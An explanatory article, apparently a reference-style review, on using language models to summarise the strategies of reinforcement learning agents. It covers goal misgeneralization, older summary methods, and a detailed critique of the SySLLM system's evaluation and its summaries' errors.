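# Using language models to describe the strategies of reinforcement learning agents

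## What it means to describe an agent's strategy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game or a simulated vehicle, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Most modern agents are neural networks, which store what they learn in their weights, often millions of numbers that nobody can read directly. A person who wants to know how such an agent behaves therefore has to watch it and describe what it does. Researchers have begun to use language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots, for this task. They give the model a written record of what the agent did and prompt it to describe the agent's strategy.

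How much to believe a description of an agent depends on the kind of claim it makes. "The agent opened the door" and "the agent is trying to open doors" sound similar but need very different evidence.

### The setting and the record

At any moment the environment is in some state: the full situation, down to the position of every wall and key. The agent usually sees only part of it, its observation. It chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward follows, which may be zero. The standard formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, a tuple of seven parts:

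$$(S, A, O, T, \Omega, R, \gamma)$$

$S$, $A$ and $O$ are the sets of possible states, actions and observations. $T$ gives the state that follows an action, $\Omega$ gives the observation that a state produces, and $R$ gives the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid o)$, is the probability that it takes action $a$ given observation $o$. If the agent has memory, its policy also depends on an internal record of earlier observations. A complete episode yields a trajectory $\tau = (o_0, a_0, r_0, o_1, \ldots, o_T)$. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), which presents a summary-writing system called SySLLM, treats a description as a function from a collection of trajectories to a text. The describing model receives these trajectories as input but has no access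 to $\pi$ itself.

A small example comes from MiniGrid, a family of two-dimensional grid tasks in which an agent with a usually limited view walks among walls, doors and keys to carry out a written mission. Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Minigrid & Miniworld*, list seven actions, among them turning left, turning right and moving forward. The usual reward, which *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) spells out, is zero until the agent reaches the goal and then 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit). With a limit of 100 steps, an invented episode might run like this:

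| Step | Observation, in words | Action | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Green square two tiles ahead, one to the left | Move forward | 0 |
| 1 | Green square one tile ahead, one to the left | Move forward | 0 |
| 2 | Green square directly to the left | Turn left | 0 |
| 3 | Green square directly ahead | Move forward | 0.964 |
| 4 | On the green square; episode over | | |

The sentences in the second column come from a captioner, a program or model that turns raw observations and actions into text. The table contains no goals, plans or memories, so if a description mentions any, the describing model has inferred them.

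### Four kinds of statement

An event statement reports what happened in one episode, such as "the agent reached the green square in four steps and turned once." A language model can get such a statement wrong, for instance by confusing left and right, but anyone can check it using only the record of that episode.

A description of an agent's strategy states what the agent does repeatedly, such as walking until it is level with the green square and only then turning. Supporting such a description requires counting how often the behavior occurs over many episodes with different starting positions. The count should include exceptions, since trained agents often act with some randomness and rarely behave the same way every time. It should also be compared with records of an agent that acts at random in the same environment, which show how much of the pattern would appear anyway. For example,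 in a room with one exit, every agent that leaves uses that exit, so this regularity is due to the room and not the agent's strategy.

A goal statement identifies what the agent pursues, such as the green square. More episodes of the same kind may not help support it, because the evidence has to include situations where different possible goals would lead to different actions.

A mechanism statement describes the process inside the agent, for example, that the network computes where the green square is and uses that location to steer. Two networks can compute identical action probabilities for every observation in different ways, so behaviour alone cannot show which process an agent uses. Finding out requires looking inside the network and, preferably, changing something there.

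### Two goals that fit every record

Suppose an agent learned in a gridworld where the green goal always lies in the top right corner. A describing model reads a thousand records, and in every one the agent walks to the green goal. The descriptions "it goes to green" and "it goes to the top right" both fit all the records.

Bayes' rule shows how little the thousand records help. Write $H_g$ for the green account and $H_c$ for the corner account. After $N$ trajectories the odds between them are

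$$\frac{P(H_g \mid \tau_1, \ldots, \tau_N)}{P(H_c \mid \tau_1, \ldots, \tau_N)} = \frac{P(H_g)}{P(H_c)} \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(\tau_i \mid H_g)}{P(\tau_i \mid H_c)}$$

Both accounts refer to the same square in every level, so they give every trajectory the same probability and each factor in the product equals 1. The odds therefore don't change, however large $N$ is. If the describing model confidently writes "the agent seeks the green goal", its confidence came from something other than the records.

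Suppose the green square is now at the left end of a corridor along the top wall, the corner at the right end is empty, and the agent starts in the middle. If the agent steps towards its target nine times out of ten under either account, one step to the right multiplies the odds in favour of the corner by nine. Three such steps multiply them by 729, so a few steps here are stronger evidence about which account is right than the whole earlier collection.

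Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) observed this in real agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse passed it by and went to the corner. They also trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Both agents could still navigate well but seemed to be pursuing the wrong goal.

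A test like this can distinguish two descriptions only if they predict different behavior in it. The coin experiment could not distinguish "it moves right" from "it moves to the end wall", so the team made the wall permeable. The agent continued through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. Yet the critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, so "the agent's goal" is a less precise phrase than it sounds.

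If an agent always starts from the same place, its behaviour could also be explained by a memorised sequence of moves with no goal behind it. Langosco and colleagues examined this case in a gridworld by computing the probability that a goal-directed agent had produced a given path. They got 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old location and about 0.07 for one that had memorised the route and got stuck when they moved the starting point.

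An agent can also have more than one goal, so a description need not choose between green and corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a mouse trained to find cheese placed anywhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. It examined about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model that used three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line. Any description that gives this agent only one goal is wrong in many mazes, so a correct description has to say when the mouse pursues each goal.

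Researchers who infer reward functions from behaviour, a practice called inverse reinforcement learning, have long known that the same actions can be optimal under several reward functions that would favour different actions in other situations. For descriptions of an agent's strategy, the practical remedy is to use records that are varied enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a maze generator that places the cheese at a random position with probability α and in its usual corner otherwise. If α is 1%, a collection of 50 episodes has about a 60% chance of containing no maze with randomly placed cheese (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), which would leave a describing model with no evidence of whether the agent seeks the cheese or the corner.

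Varying the training levels also changes the agent. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made their agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. The description "it goes for the coin" may therefore be true of one CoinRun agent and false of another that behaves much the same in ordinary episodes.

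### Claims about the inside of the network

The maze-solving mouse also provides an example of evidence for a mechanism. Mini and colleagues found 128 channels halfway through the network, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, and picked out by eye eleven in which the active spot followed the cheese. At the square where the mouse had to choose which way to go, they replaced the activations in those eleven channels with activations from a different maze. The preferred action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze.

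That is good evidence that the channels carry the cheese's position and that the position matters to the policy, but it is incomplete. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry something else. Moving the actual cheese steered the mouse better than any edit did, so the team concluded that it had not found all the relevant circuits. A model that describes an agent's strategy from trajectories alone has much less information to work with.

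An agent's behaviour does put some limits on what its mechanism could be. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fends off monsters to unlock up to 22 achievements. The player sees only four cells to either side and three up and down, so an agent that reliably walks back to a lake it left long ago must have kept some trace of where the lake is. Records of its behaviour support the claim that it has a memory of the lake, but they cannot show what form the memory takes.

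### Describing strategies before language models

One older approach shows people selected video clips. The best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, picks moments when a wrong move would cost the most. An earlier version of the SySLLM paper, *From Actions to Words* (2025), gives the measure:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. HIGHLIGHTS measures a state's importance as the difference between its highest and lowest action values. Next to lava, the best action might have a value of 0.9 and the worst 0, so the importance is 0.9. On open floor, where the values might be 0.90 and 0.87, it is 0.03. The method keeps the most important moments with a few steps on either side, and a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also avoids near-duplicates.

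The viewer has to work out what the clips have in common and whether it holds in the hours of behaviour left out of the summary. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that users sometimes could not tell which part of the behaviour a clip was meant to show. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents that act alike at the critical moments will have similar summaries, even if they differ greatly in overall ability.

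Saliency maps mark the parts of an input that most affect the network's output. Langosco and colleagues made these maps for their CoinRun critic, and the maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. Each map gives a useful hint about one image, but the reader still has to infer why the highlighted parts matter and, from that, what strategy the agent follows.

Decision trees imitate the policy with a branching series of questions, such as whether there is a door ahead or whether the agent is holding a key. A small tree is easy to read but may imitate the agent poorly, and an accurate tree may be too large to understand. Admoni and colleagues say that such symbolic methods often fail when observations are complex or partial. Even with a good tree, the reader still has to work out the agent's strategy from the branches.

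*A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022) came closest to producing a written strategy. Its agents fought small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with an enemy command centre as the main target. The team recorded 1,000 battles each from a hand-written expert, a trained agent and a random agent, and described every moment with 51 features, such as whether enemy units defend the command centre. They sorted the expert's traces into four clusters by similarity, and did the same with the trained agent's. Then they searched each cluster for formulas in temporal logic, a notation for what holds next, later, or until something else happens. One template states that at some point condition C holds, and from the next step the agent does A for *d* steps, at least a fraction *r* of the time. The template includes a fraction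 because an agent that does something 95% of the time would fail a strict "always".

To score a formula they compared *p*, the share of the agent's traces that satisfy it, with *q*, the share of the random agent's:

$$D = p \ln \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

In one of the expert's clusters, there was no Starport, a building worth capturing, in 72% of traces, compared with 54% of the random agent's. This pattern scores only 0.07. Ground units then stood idle for 200 steps in 44% of the cluster's traces but almost never in the random agent's, a pattern that scores 1.76. The idling is the better candidate for a strategy, and the expert was programmed to hold back when no attack looked winnable.

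Sequeira and colleagues had written the expert's rules, so they could check the formulas against them, and the match was good. They had no known rules to check against for the trained agent. Its largest cluster held 535 of 900 traces, and the team watched replays to find out what those traces had in common. The units often wandered around the centre of the map, which the team attributed to indecision, reasoning that the search would otherwise have found a tactic. That conclusion seems hasty, since the search could only find tactics that its templates and 51 features could express, and the team had chosen the features partly with the expert's rules in mind. The method relied on people both to choose what the formulas could mention and to interpret the clusters.

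### Familiar environments and what a model already knows

A language model could do much of that interpretive work. This would be most useful if the model could do it zero-shot, meaning with instructions but without worked examples or training on the task. Training a specialized model would require many agents with known, correct descriptions, and such descriptions are scarce.

But the usual test environments are famous. Besides MiniGrid and Crafter, three come from Gymnasium, a widely used library that the Farama Foundation maintains:

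- In Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to bring it down on a landing pad.
- In Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake* it crosses a grid of ice from start to goal without falling into a hole, and the ice is slippery, so it does not always move the way it chose.
- In Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, usually written MountainCar, a car at the bottom of a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill with an engine too weak to climb it directly.

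A language model trained on text about MountainCar can write "the agent rocks back and forth to build momentum" without being given a single trajectory, and the description will be true of nearly any car that reaches the top. In Lunar Lander, the pad is always at coordinates (0,0), so "it steers for the pad" and "it steers for the origin" fit the same flights, as with green and corner above. MiniGrid's goal squares are green by default (*BabyAI*, 2018), and a model that has this information will describe a walk to the corner as a walk to the goal.

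A describing model can score well without using an agent's records. If nine agents in ten play an environment with the standard strategy, a model that always describes that strategy is right 90% of the time, but it is wrong about the tenth agent, which is the one worth describing. Agents can also stray far from good play. In Hafner's original tests of Crafter, human experts scored 50.5% and the best learning algorithm scored 10.0%. One algorithm mostly drank and foraged, while another made stone tools and occasionally grew its own food. Knowing how to play Crafter well would have helped little in describing any of them.

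Prior knowledge can improve a description as well as contaminate it. With prior knowledge of what keys are for, a model can compress twenty steps into "it fetches the key and opens the door", and Admoni and colleagues rely on this kind of knowledge. They also warn that careless use of language models produces fluent, plausible accounts that do not match the policy. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, adds that the more abstract and fluent an explanation becomes, the harder it is to tell whether it is faithful. A statement needs to be grounded, meaning that it rests on the supplied record. One check is to swap in the record of an agent that behaves differently and see whether the description changes. Another is to disguise the environment so that the model cannot recognise it.

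## Written summaries compared with experts and tested on users

SySLLM (Synthesized Summary using Large Language Models) takes a batch of an agent's episodes, turns every step into text, and prompts a language model to write a summary of about a page on how the agent behaves. *From Actions to Words* describes two tests of these summaries. In the first, graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched the agents and wrote their own summaries for comparison. In the second, 192 members of the public compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video clips. The summaries did well in both tests, but the judges saw only about two minutes of each agent, far less than the language model had read, which makes their approval weaker evidence that the summaries are accurate.

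### Turning episodes into text

The system starts with two captioners:

$$C_{\text{obs}}: O \to \Sigma^*, \qquad C_{\text{act}}: A \to \Sigma^*$$

$\Sigma^*$ is the set of all text strings. $C_{\text{obs}}$ turns an observation into a description such as "The agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left", and $C_{\text{act}}$ turns an action into a phrase such as "move forward". The team wrote both by hand as rule-based programs. The MiniGrid captioner names the objects in view and gives their distance from the agent in tiles. For Crafter, the team extended this captioner to cover the inventory, health, nearby threats and achievements unlocked so far.

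Each step of an episode then becomes an entry in what the team calls the textual experience buffer:

$$TEB_\pi = \langle e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_L \rangle, \qquad e_t = \langle C_{\text{obs}}(o_t),\ C_{\text{act}}(a_t),\ r_t,\ \text{episode number} \rangle$$

In practice, $r_t$ is the total reward so far in the episode. The walk to the green square in the previous section would take up four entries, and the first would be roughly "episode 1, green square two tiles ahead and one to the left, move forward, reward 0."

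The describing model receives only this text, so it cannot report anything that the captioner leaves out. The captioner also adds information by giving the language model familiar words such as "key", "locked door" and "lava", whereas the agent's network receives numerical codes.

The buffer contains other facts only indirectly, such as how far the agent can see. If an agent sees a 3 × 3 patch of the grid, its captions never mention anything more than two tiles ahead, so a careful reader could work out the limit.

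### What the prompt asks for

The prompt consists of general instructions, a description of the environment, the buffer, and instructions for the output. Five of the six environments come from MiniGrid. In Unlock, the one with the most agents, the agent has to pick up a key and open a locked door within 70 steps. The environment description for Unlock includes this goal, the possible actions and the step limit. The output instructions require a concise summary that a non-technical reader can follow, with numbers and without trivial statements.

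The general instructions list ten topics to cover, including recurring patterns, how efficiently the agent finds keys and doors, how it navigates, how random its actions are, and how far it can see. Because the list includes vision, the model could comment on it in a summary without having identified it as important.

The method is zero-shot, but the prompt took a lot of human work. The team's first prompt just asked for a description of the agent's behaviour, and the results were too generic. Over several rounds of reading outputs, the team added the list of topics, divided the prompt into labelled parts, and asked for numbers and for comparisons between episodes.

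### When the buffer is too long

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. If the buffer exceeds a budget of $\kappa$ tokens (word fragments), SySLLM splits it into $M$ separate pieces that each fit, summarises every piece, and then summarises the summaries:

$$S_i = S_\theta\big(TEB^{(i)}\big), \quad i = 1, \ldots, M, \qquad T = S_\theta\big(\{S_1, \ldots, S_M\}\big)$$

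$S_\theta$ stands for one round of summarising with the language model. If the combined intermediate summaries are still too long, the procedure splits them again.

For Crafter, the team recorded five episodes per agent, had the language model summarise each one, and combined the five summaries. This was necessary because the trained agent's episodes last about 235 steps on average, and each step comes with an inventory and a text version of the visible grid.

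The drawback is that the model writes the final description without access to the episodes. If an agent makes one odd detour in each of five episodes, every first-round summary might leave it out as incidental, and the final description would then omit a habit that appeared in all five. The Crafter prompt also includes an instruction to calculate how much the mix of actions varies between episodes, which the model can do only if the first-round summaries happen to include the counts.

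### Choosing one summary out of ten

Language models give different answers when run repeatedly on the same prompt, so SySLLM generates $K$ candidate summaries and picks one. An embedding model, a network that maps a text to a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings land close together, converts each candidate $T_i$ into a vector $\phi(T_i)$. SySLLM then computes the average of these vectors, called the centroid, and each candidate's distance from it:

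$$c = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \phi(T_i), \qquad d_i = \lVert \phi(T_i) - c \rVert_2$$

It keeps the candidate whose distance ranks in the middle:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T_i} \left| \operatorname{rank}(d_i) - \frac{K}{2} \right|$$

With ten candidates, that is the fifth closest to the centroid. The team reasons that candidates near the centroid tend to contain general statements that would fit many situations, while those far away go into details of particular episodes, so the middle is a compromise.

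This procedure usefully removes unusual summaries, but it cannot detect wrong ones because it doesn't check them against the buffer. If eight of the ten candidates share a mistake, the centroid shifts towards those eight, and the selected summary will probably contain the mistake.

### What the model wrote about each agent

The team used gpt-4-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, and applied it to nine policies. Three of them play Unlock: a "goal-directed" agent with a wide view, a "short-sighted" agent that sees only a 3 × 3 patch, and an agent that acts at random. Four more play other MiniGrid levels, one per level. The last two play Crafter. One is a trained agent that the team calls the resource collector, and the other acts at random. The buffer held 50 episodes for each MiniGrid agent and five for each Crafter agent.

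According to the model, the goal-directed agent "consistently turns towards the nearest key or door" and finishes in 15 to 25 steps with "near-maximal" rewards. The short-sighted agent "follows a right-wall method, moving forward until encountering an obstacle before turning". The random agent "exhibits unstructured behavior, often repeating unnecessary actions", such as toggling doors several times or picking up keys and dropping them. The Crafter agent "consistently prioritizes gathering essential resources such as wood, stone, and drink", reliably makes basic tools, occasionally fights zombies, and "struggles with more advanced achievements".

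Much of this is right. Over 500 test episodes, the goal-directed agent opened the door 93% of the time and took 20 steps on average. The short-sighted agent opened it 77% of the time and took 44 steps, and the random agent never opened it. The Crafter agent unlocked an average of 11.33 of the game's 22 achievements, which is consistent with an agent that does the basics well and gets stuck later.

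The team also treats figures like these as support for the claims about strategy. For example, it lists "turns toward nearest key/door" next to the success rate of 0.93, but an agent that explored the room in a fixed order could have the same success rate. The standard Unlock level also has only one key and one door, so "nearest" adds little. For Lava Gap, a level where the agent must pass through an opening in a strip of lava, the team pairs the claim "jumps gap consistently" with a success rate of 1.00. MiniGrid agents cannot jump, and the success rate did not help reveal that error.

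The full summary of the goal-directed agent has more serious problems, and a reader can check several of its statements against the set-up:

- The model refers to 70 episodes, but the buffer held 50. Seventy is the step limit given in the prompt.
- It finds no evidence that the agent ever gets stuck. If the agent fails 7% of the time, 50 episodes will include at least one failure with probability 97% (1 − 0.93⁵⁰). The 7% is an average over three training runs, so the run in question may have been better than that.
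- It describes the agent's decisions as "heavily influenced by its immediate field of vision" and infers that the agent has a limited range of perception. This is the agent with the wide view.

The claim about the goal-directed agent's vision matters most, because the model wrote nearly the same sentence about the short-sighted agent, for which it is correct. The published list of insights includes the sentence for the short-sighted agent, where it looks like a real discovery, but omits it for the goal-directed agent. The lists therefore make the two descriptions look more different than the full versions do. The captions had enough information to tell the agents apart, since only the goal-directed agent ever reacted to objects several tiles away. The prompt asked about vision, and the model seems to have given a stock answer both times.

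The description of the random Crafter agent has a similar weakness. The model correctly identified the agent as bad at the game, but explained its poor play as if it had been trying to do well. It described the agent's behaviour as "predictable" and reported a failure to learn from past mistakes, although an agent that picks uniformly among 17 actions is as hard to predict as possible and cannot learn. The model also reported a high frequency of "noop", the action of doing nothing, which a uniform choice would produce about 6% of the time.

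### Scoring the summaries against experts

Six graduate students served as experts, three for each agent. Each watched a video of about 120 seconds and wrote a summary, following almost the same instructions given to the language model. The team broke every summary into key points, each a single claim about behaviour, and matched the points by hand. A full match scored 1, a partial match 0.5 and no match 0.

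Recall measures how many of the experts' points the model also made. With $m$ experts, where $\mathcal{K}^j_{\text{exp}}$ is the set of points from expert $j$ and $\mathcal{K}_{\text{LLM}}$ the set from the model:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}^j_{\text{exp}}} \max_{k' \in \mathcal{K}_{\text{LLM}}} \text{match}(k, k')}{|\mathcal{K}^j_{\text{exp}}|}$$

Precision measures how many of the model's points an expert accepts. Any point the expert had already made counts as matched. The expert then marks each remaining point as matched, partially matched or not matched.

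In an invented example, an expert writes four points about an Unlock agent: it fetches the key before going to the door, it takes short paths, it sometimes spins on the spot, and it prefers left turns. The model's summary fully matches the first two, partly matches the one about spinning, and does not mention left turns. Recall is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625. The summary has five points, these three and two others. The expert accepts one of the others and rejects the other, so precision is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.70.

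These are the scores in *From Actions to Words*, with the three experts' individual scores before each mean:

| Agent | Recall, by expert | Mean recall | Precision, by expert | Mean precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlock, goal-directed | 0.500, 0.643, 0.917 | 0.687 | 0.864, 0.864, 0.864 | 0.864 |
| Unlock, short-sighted | 0.800, 0.833, 1.000 | 0.878 | 0.846, 0.807, 0.923 | 0.839 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 0.583, 0.833, 0.800 | 0.739 | 0.692, 0.692, 0.923 | 0.769 |
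| Lava Gap | 0.667, 0.786, 0.929 | 0.794 | 0.769, 0.846, 0.818 | 0.811 |
| Red-Blue Doors | 0.857, 0.857, 0.900 | 0.871 | 0.767, 0.867, 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Crossing | 0.750, 0.917, 1.000 | 0.914 | 0.731, 0.808, 0.846 | 0.795 |
| Crafter, resource collector | 0.938, 0.938, 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.893, 0.857, 0.864 | 0.871 |
| Crafter, random | 0.929, 1.000, 0.778 | 0.902 | 0.917, 0.958, 0.857 | 0.929 |
| All eight | | 0.840 | | 0.839 |

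Mean recall ranges from 0.687 to 0.931 and mean precision from 0.769 to 0.929. Three of the printed means don't match the individual scores beside them. Precision should be 0.859 for the short-sighted agent and 0.911 for the random Crafter agent, and recall for Crossing should be 0.889. These corrections barely change the overall averages. The random Unlock agent has no scores. Four of the eight agents fall below 0.8 on at least one of the two measures, so the team's statement that recall and precision are consistently above 0.8 is true only of the overall averages.

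The individual scores are consistent with summaries of roughly 11 to 15 points, so at a precision of 0.839, a typical summary loses about two points' worth of credit. The team describes this as minimal hallucination. Its one example of hallucination is the claim that the Crossing agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", which all three experts rejected. MiniGrid has no action for checking, so the claim was about what happens inside the network, though it was worded as a description of behaviour.

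### How far expert agreement can be trusted

The two scores measure agreement with experts who had less evidence than the model. In two minutes of video, a person can see that an agent goes for the key first. They would have trouble seeing that it turns right in 80% of ambiguous positions, and might reject that claim even if it were true. They might also accept a plausible claim that longer viewing would disprove. When scoring precision, the experts seem more likely to have accepted false claims than rejected true ones, because they judged most of the extra points only after reading them in confident prose. Experts who watched the goal-directed agent gave its summary 0.864 for precision, although several statements in the full text do not fit the set-up.

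The shared instructions also raise recall. The experts received the same ten topics and the same description of the environment as the model. If both are told to comment on efficiency, obstacles and field of vision, both will make a point about each, and many of these points will match. Sharing the instructions makes the comparison between the model and the experts fair, as the team intended, but it makes the scores less informative about whether the model can work out by itself what is distinctive about an agent.

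Length has a similar effect. The instructions asked experts for about five insights, but the model made more than twice as many points, so it had more chances to match what an expert wrote.

The scores also lack a reference point. For the goal-directed agent, the summary's recall was 0.500 against one expert's notes and 0.917 against another's, so the experts must have written quite different things. The team could have computed how well each expert's summary covers the other experts' points. A recall of 0.84 would be impressive if two experts typically covered 60% of each other's points, but mediocre if they covered 95%.

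The team reports that its annotators gave the matches identical labels 70% of the time, and that Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that corrects for agreement by chance, averaged 0.72. It is odd that the coefficient is higher, since correcting for chance can only lower the raw agreement. The team may have used a version that gives partial credit for labels that are close but not identical.

### Readers preferred the text but did not identify agents better

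For the user study, the team recruited 200 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and kept 192 after removing those who failed attention checks or finished implausibly fast. Participants learned the rules of Unlock and passed a quiz before starting.

In the first task, each participant watched a 120-second video of either the goal-directed or the short-sighted agent. They then saw two summaries of that agent, the SySLLM text and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video, in an order that varied between participants. They rated each summary from 1 to 7 on eight statements about qualities such as clarity, completeness and accuracy. The text scored higher on all eight. The paired t-statistic was 13.99, which for 192 people corresponds to an average difference of about one standard deviation. When asked which summary better reflected the agent's policy, 75.5% of participants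 chose the text.

The second task tested whether people had learned from the summaries. For each of the three Unlock agents, participants saw a text or video summary and had to pick the matching agent from three 20-second videos. Both groups did better than the one-in-three rate expected from guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent.

The study shows that any advantage in identification is much less clear than the advantage in ratings, but it does not establish that text and clips work equally well. If the two groups were about the same size, each had around 96 people. Assuming about 70% answer correctly, the gap between them would have to reach roughly 13 percentage points to be significant, and a true gap of 15 points could easily go undetected.

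### Why the ratings and the identification results differ

The questionnaire is part of the explanation. One statement was that the summary offers insights "not immediately apparent from watching the demonstration video alone", and another was that the participant prefers the summary to just watching the video. Participants had just watched two minutes of the agent, so a reel of clips gave them more footage, while the text gave them something new. This put the clips at a disadvantage on these statements, whatever the text contained.

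Text also supplies reasons. One participant wrote that the agent sometimes "seems to turn random corners" and that "The summary explains why." People want reasons from an explanation, but the participants could not check the ones they were given. Someone who reads that an agent follows the right-hand wall will see wall-following in the video, and a confident but false reason might have been just as satisfying. The study included no deliberately wrong summary, so it did not test whether participants would notice one.

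When the task was to identify the short-sighted agent, people who had read the text were significantly more confident than those who had seen the clips (p = 0.0008), but not significantly more accurate. This looks like a mild case of the false sense of understanding that Admoni warns fluent explanations can give.

The identification task was also a poor test of whether the summaries conveyed strategy. The three agents differ greatly in skill, with success rates of 93%, 77% and zero, so a participant who picks up only "efficient" or "unstructured" from the text can often find the right video. Two agents with the same success rate but different methods would have been a much better test, because participants would have needed the description of the method to tell them apart.

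People who read SySLLM's summaries had a harder task than those who watched clips. They had to imagine how the written descriptions would look as movement on a grid, while the other group compared video with video. Since the text did as well as the clips despite this, it may have conveyed more.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises the behaviour of groups of agents that act without a central controller. The summaries show the order in which the agents carry out tasks and when they cooperate, and are supplemented with answers to questions such as "When" and "Why not". In the user studies, people answered questions about the agents significantly better and also rated their understanding and satisfaction higher. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but questions about behaviour seem a better measure than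 picking out a video, because they test the content of the summary directly.

Showing the experts' summaries to a third group of users would also have helped. The 75.5% preference is for text over clips, so it doesn't show whether users liked the generated summaries in particular or just liked having text.

### How much came from the trajectories

The best evidence that the model used the records comes from the three Unlock agents. Only the episodes differed, not the environment, yet the model wrote three clearly different descriptions. If it had relied on general knowledge about keys and locked doors, it would have written that the random agent fetches the key and opens the door. Instead, it reported that the agent repeatedly toggled and dropped keys.

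This shows that the records affected the text, but they may have done so mainly through the reward. Every entry in the buffer includes the reward so far, and nearly all of the random agent's episodes run to the limit of 70 steps with a reward of zero. A model could classify the agent as incompetent from those numbers alone and fill in the details with typical features of incompetent play.

Many of the other published insights follow from the task and the success rate. In Red-Blue Doors, the task is to open the red door and then the blue one, so every successful agent "prioritizes opening the red door before the blue door". In Lava Gap, touching lava ends the episode in failure, so an agent with a success rate of 1.00 must avoid lava. These statements are true and experts will agree with them, but anyone who knew the rules and the success rate could have written them without seeing an episode.

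But neither the rules of Unlock nor a success rate of 77% suggests the right-wall method, so if the claim is true, the model must have found it in the captions. This is the most interesting claim in the published summaries of the Unlock agents. The team could have checked it with a few lines of code, by counting how often the short-sighted agent has a wall on its right and comparing that with the random agent in the same room, but the paper reports no such count.

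Neither the paper nor its appendix includes a control in which the model writes a summary from the prompt without any trajectories, so readers cannot tell how much of the 0.840 recall the model would achieve from the prompt and general knowledge alone. Disguising the environment, which later studies tried, would address the same problem.

The team also did not test the system without parts such as the environment description, recursive summarising or the choice among candidates, and it used only one language model. A newer model might well avoid mistakes like the 70 episodes. Its training data would also include more about MiniGrid, which makes the missing control more important.

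The same three experts wrote notes on both the goal-directed and the short-sighted agent. Without any new agents or experts, the team could therefore score each agent's summary against the notes on the other agent. If recall stayed close to the original 0.687 and 0.878, most of the matching points would be about Unlock in general. A sharp drop would mean that the summaries contain information specific to each agent.

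## Explanations of single decisions, rated for accuracy

A sentence in a summary of a whole agent can cover hundreds of episodes, so checking it takes work. Some researchers instead show the describing model one state and the action the agent took there, ask why the agent took that action, and have people or another language model rate the answer. If the model writes that a lander fired its left engine because it was tilting left, a rater can easily look up the tilt, but it is harder to determine whether the tilt was the reason.

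Language models have done well at explaining single decisions when the prompt contained an analysis of what drove the decision. Without that analysis, they often gave the reason a sensible agent would have had.

### Explaining an action with a decision path

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, put a decision tree between the agent and the language model. They first fit the tree to the agent's behaviour:

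$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \ \mathbb{E}_{s, a \sim \pi^*} \big[ \mathcal{L}(s, a, \pi) \big]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the agent's policy, $\Pi$ is the set of candidate trees, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when a tree chooses a different action from the agent. The fitting procedure, DAgger, lets the unfinished tree act in the environment, records what the agent would do in the states the tree reaches, and adds those choices to the training data. Without these examples, small mistakes would take the tree into states it had never learned about. Because DAgger has to query the agent in new states, a fixed collection of trajectories is not enough.

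To explain an action, the system follows the tree from root to leaf and writes each test as a sentence. The prompt contains this list, called the decision path, along with a description of the environment, instructions for reading the path, and three worked examples. Because of the examples, the method is not zero-shot.

The main test is a search-and-rescue game with 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims, some of whom lie under the rubble. The team wrote the agents' rules by hand, so it knew the correct answers. "Rescue" agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. "Search" agents explore every room first. "Fixed" agents ignore everything and walk a set route.

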